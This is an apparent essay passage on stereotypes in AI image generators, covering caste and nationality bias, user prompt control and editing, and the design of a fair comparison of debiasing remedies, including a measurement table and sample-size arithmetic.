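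A local generator may also repeat local prejudices. Ghosh and colleagues asked generators other than Kalaido for pictures of college professors from two Hindu caste groups. The Brahmin professor, from the most privileged caste, appeared in what looked like a classroom, while the Dalit professor stood outdoors with students sitting on the ground. In pictures set at a temple, the Brahmin was inside and the Dalit was outside, which matches a real history of exclusion. They show no Kalaido pictures for these prompts. Indian data and annotators could correct foreign ideas about India but leave caste prejudice in place, especially if few of the annotators were Dalits.

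Kalaido therefore fits the community view only to the extent that its makers consult the whole community. A regional generator could also improve depictions of gender, since developers in India are better placed to find out how hijra people want to be depicted and to handle the words for them in Indian languages. However, a regional company is more exposed to pressure from a regional government, which matters in countries that punish people for their gender expression.

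### What users can specify or correct

Users have more control now than when most of these studies began. The simplest way to control an image is to put the details in the prompt, and newer generators follow prompts better. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nano Banana 2 is less likely than its predecessors to leave out requested details or add unnecessary ones. OpenAI also mentions personalisation settings, which let ChatGPT users change the default.

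Someone who wants a picture of a nonbinary accountant could ask for a 55-year-old with short grey hair, a plain green jumper and a "they/them" badge. Early generators would probably have garbled the text on the badge, but OpenAI described reliable text as one of the strengths of its 2025 generator.

Editing helps when the first picture is wrong. With ChatGPT Images 2.5, a user can change the setting, style or composition while keeping more of the other details, or start from a sketch. If an Egyptian engineer appears in front of a pyramid, the user could ask for a car park instead and keep the engineer. OpenAI also added templates and shared prompts. A community group could use these to pass on prompts that work well, but a popular template containing a stereotype would spread it.

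Google says Nano Banana 2 also uses pictures from web searches to depict specific subjects more accurately. This could help it depict a particular garment or a street in Kampala. But it might make pictures of "a nonbinary person" less accurate, since a search may return the same pink-haired stock pictures that generators have already learned from. No published study appears to have tested either case.

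User control doesn't always work, even when the request is clear. When prompted for Indigenous Americans wearing caps, for example, Stable Diffusion XL left out the caps. Newer generators may do better, but no published test appears to have repeated that prompt on them. Control also shifts work to the user, and Ghosh and colleagues, who recommend detailed prompts, concede that this unfairly burdens marginalised people.

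The researchers suggest that the generator could ask the user a question. If a user typed "Mexican", for example, it could explain that generators often add sombreros and ask whether the user wanted any. The researchers would also like generators to refuse to draw a default person from a vague prompt, or to offer several different pictures to choose from. A question would help users who had not noticed the stereotype, but it would become tiresome if it appeared for every nationality, and many users would probably click whatever dismissed it.

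Customisation suits the view that images should be realistic, if realistic means matching what the user expects. It also suits the view that no single picture is right, because the user chooses what a nonbinary person looks like. But the results depend on the user's knowledge and goodwill. Ungless and colleagues note that the tools that let people make pictures of themselves can also help others make hateful ones.

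### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair comparison would apply each remedy to the same open model, with the same prompts and starting noise, and include a version with no remedy. Judges would not know which version made each picture. The table shows what researchers would need to record for one prompt about a nationality and one about a nonbinary person.

| Measure | "A person from Mexico cooking" | "A nonbinary person cooking" |
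|---|---|---|
| Markers | Share wearing sombreros, compared with what Mexicans wear to cook | Share with bright hair or flags, compared with a survey of nonbinary people |
| Loss of meaning | Whether Mexicans think the kitchen could be in Mexico | Whether the word still changes the set of pictures |
| Variety | Range of ages, skin tones, clothes and kitchens | The same, plus separate ratings of masculinity and femininity |
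| Judgment of the people shown | Mexicans of different regions, classes and ethnicities | Nonbinary people in several countries |
| Refusals | Share of requests that return no picture | The same, compared with requests for men and women |
| Side effects | Pictures of other countries and of historical Mexico | Pictures of men and women |

The researchers should report these results separately, because prompt rewriting might do best on markers and worst on loss of meaning, and an average would hide that. How much weight each result deserves also depends on the view. A realist would care most about the comparison with real kitchens, while a supporter of the community view would start with the judgments of the people shown.

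The comparison should also count the user's effort. If each picture has a chance *p* of being acceptable, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Suppose that 80% of pictures are acceptable to people who ask for a man or a woman, but only 20% to people who ask for someone nonbinary. The first group needs 1.25 attempts on average and the second needs five. A remedy that raised the 20% to 40% would halve the second group's average to 2.5 attempts, still twice as many as the first group needs. Testers would also have to time any editing, since a picture that needs ten minutes of corrections should not count as a success on the first attempt.

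Detecting a fall in a marker from 30% of pictures to 20% would take about 290 pictures for each version, by the usual statistical standards. The pictures should come from many prompts, because a remedy that works for kitchen scenes may fail for wedding scenes.

Researchers should also test the remedies in combination. Commercial generators rewrite prompts by default, so a model retrained to draw ordinary Mexican cooks could still receive a prompt with a sombrero added. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing the original and retrained models, each with and without the usual rewriting. If retraining helped only when the rewriting was off, the developer would have to fix the rewriting before users saw any benefit.
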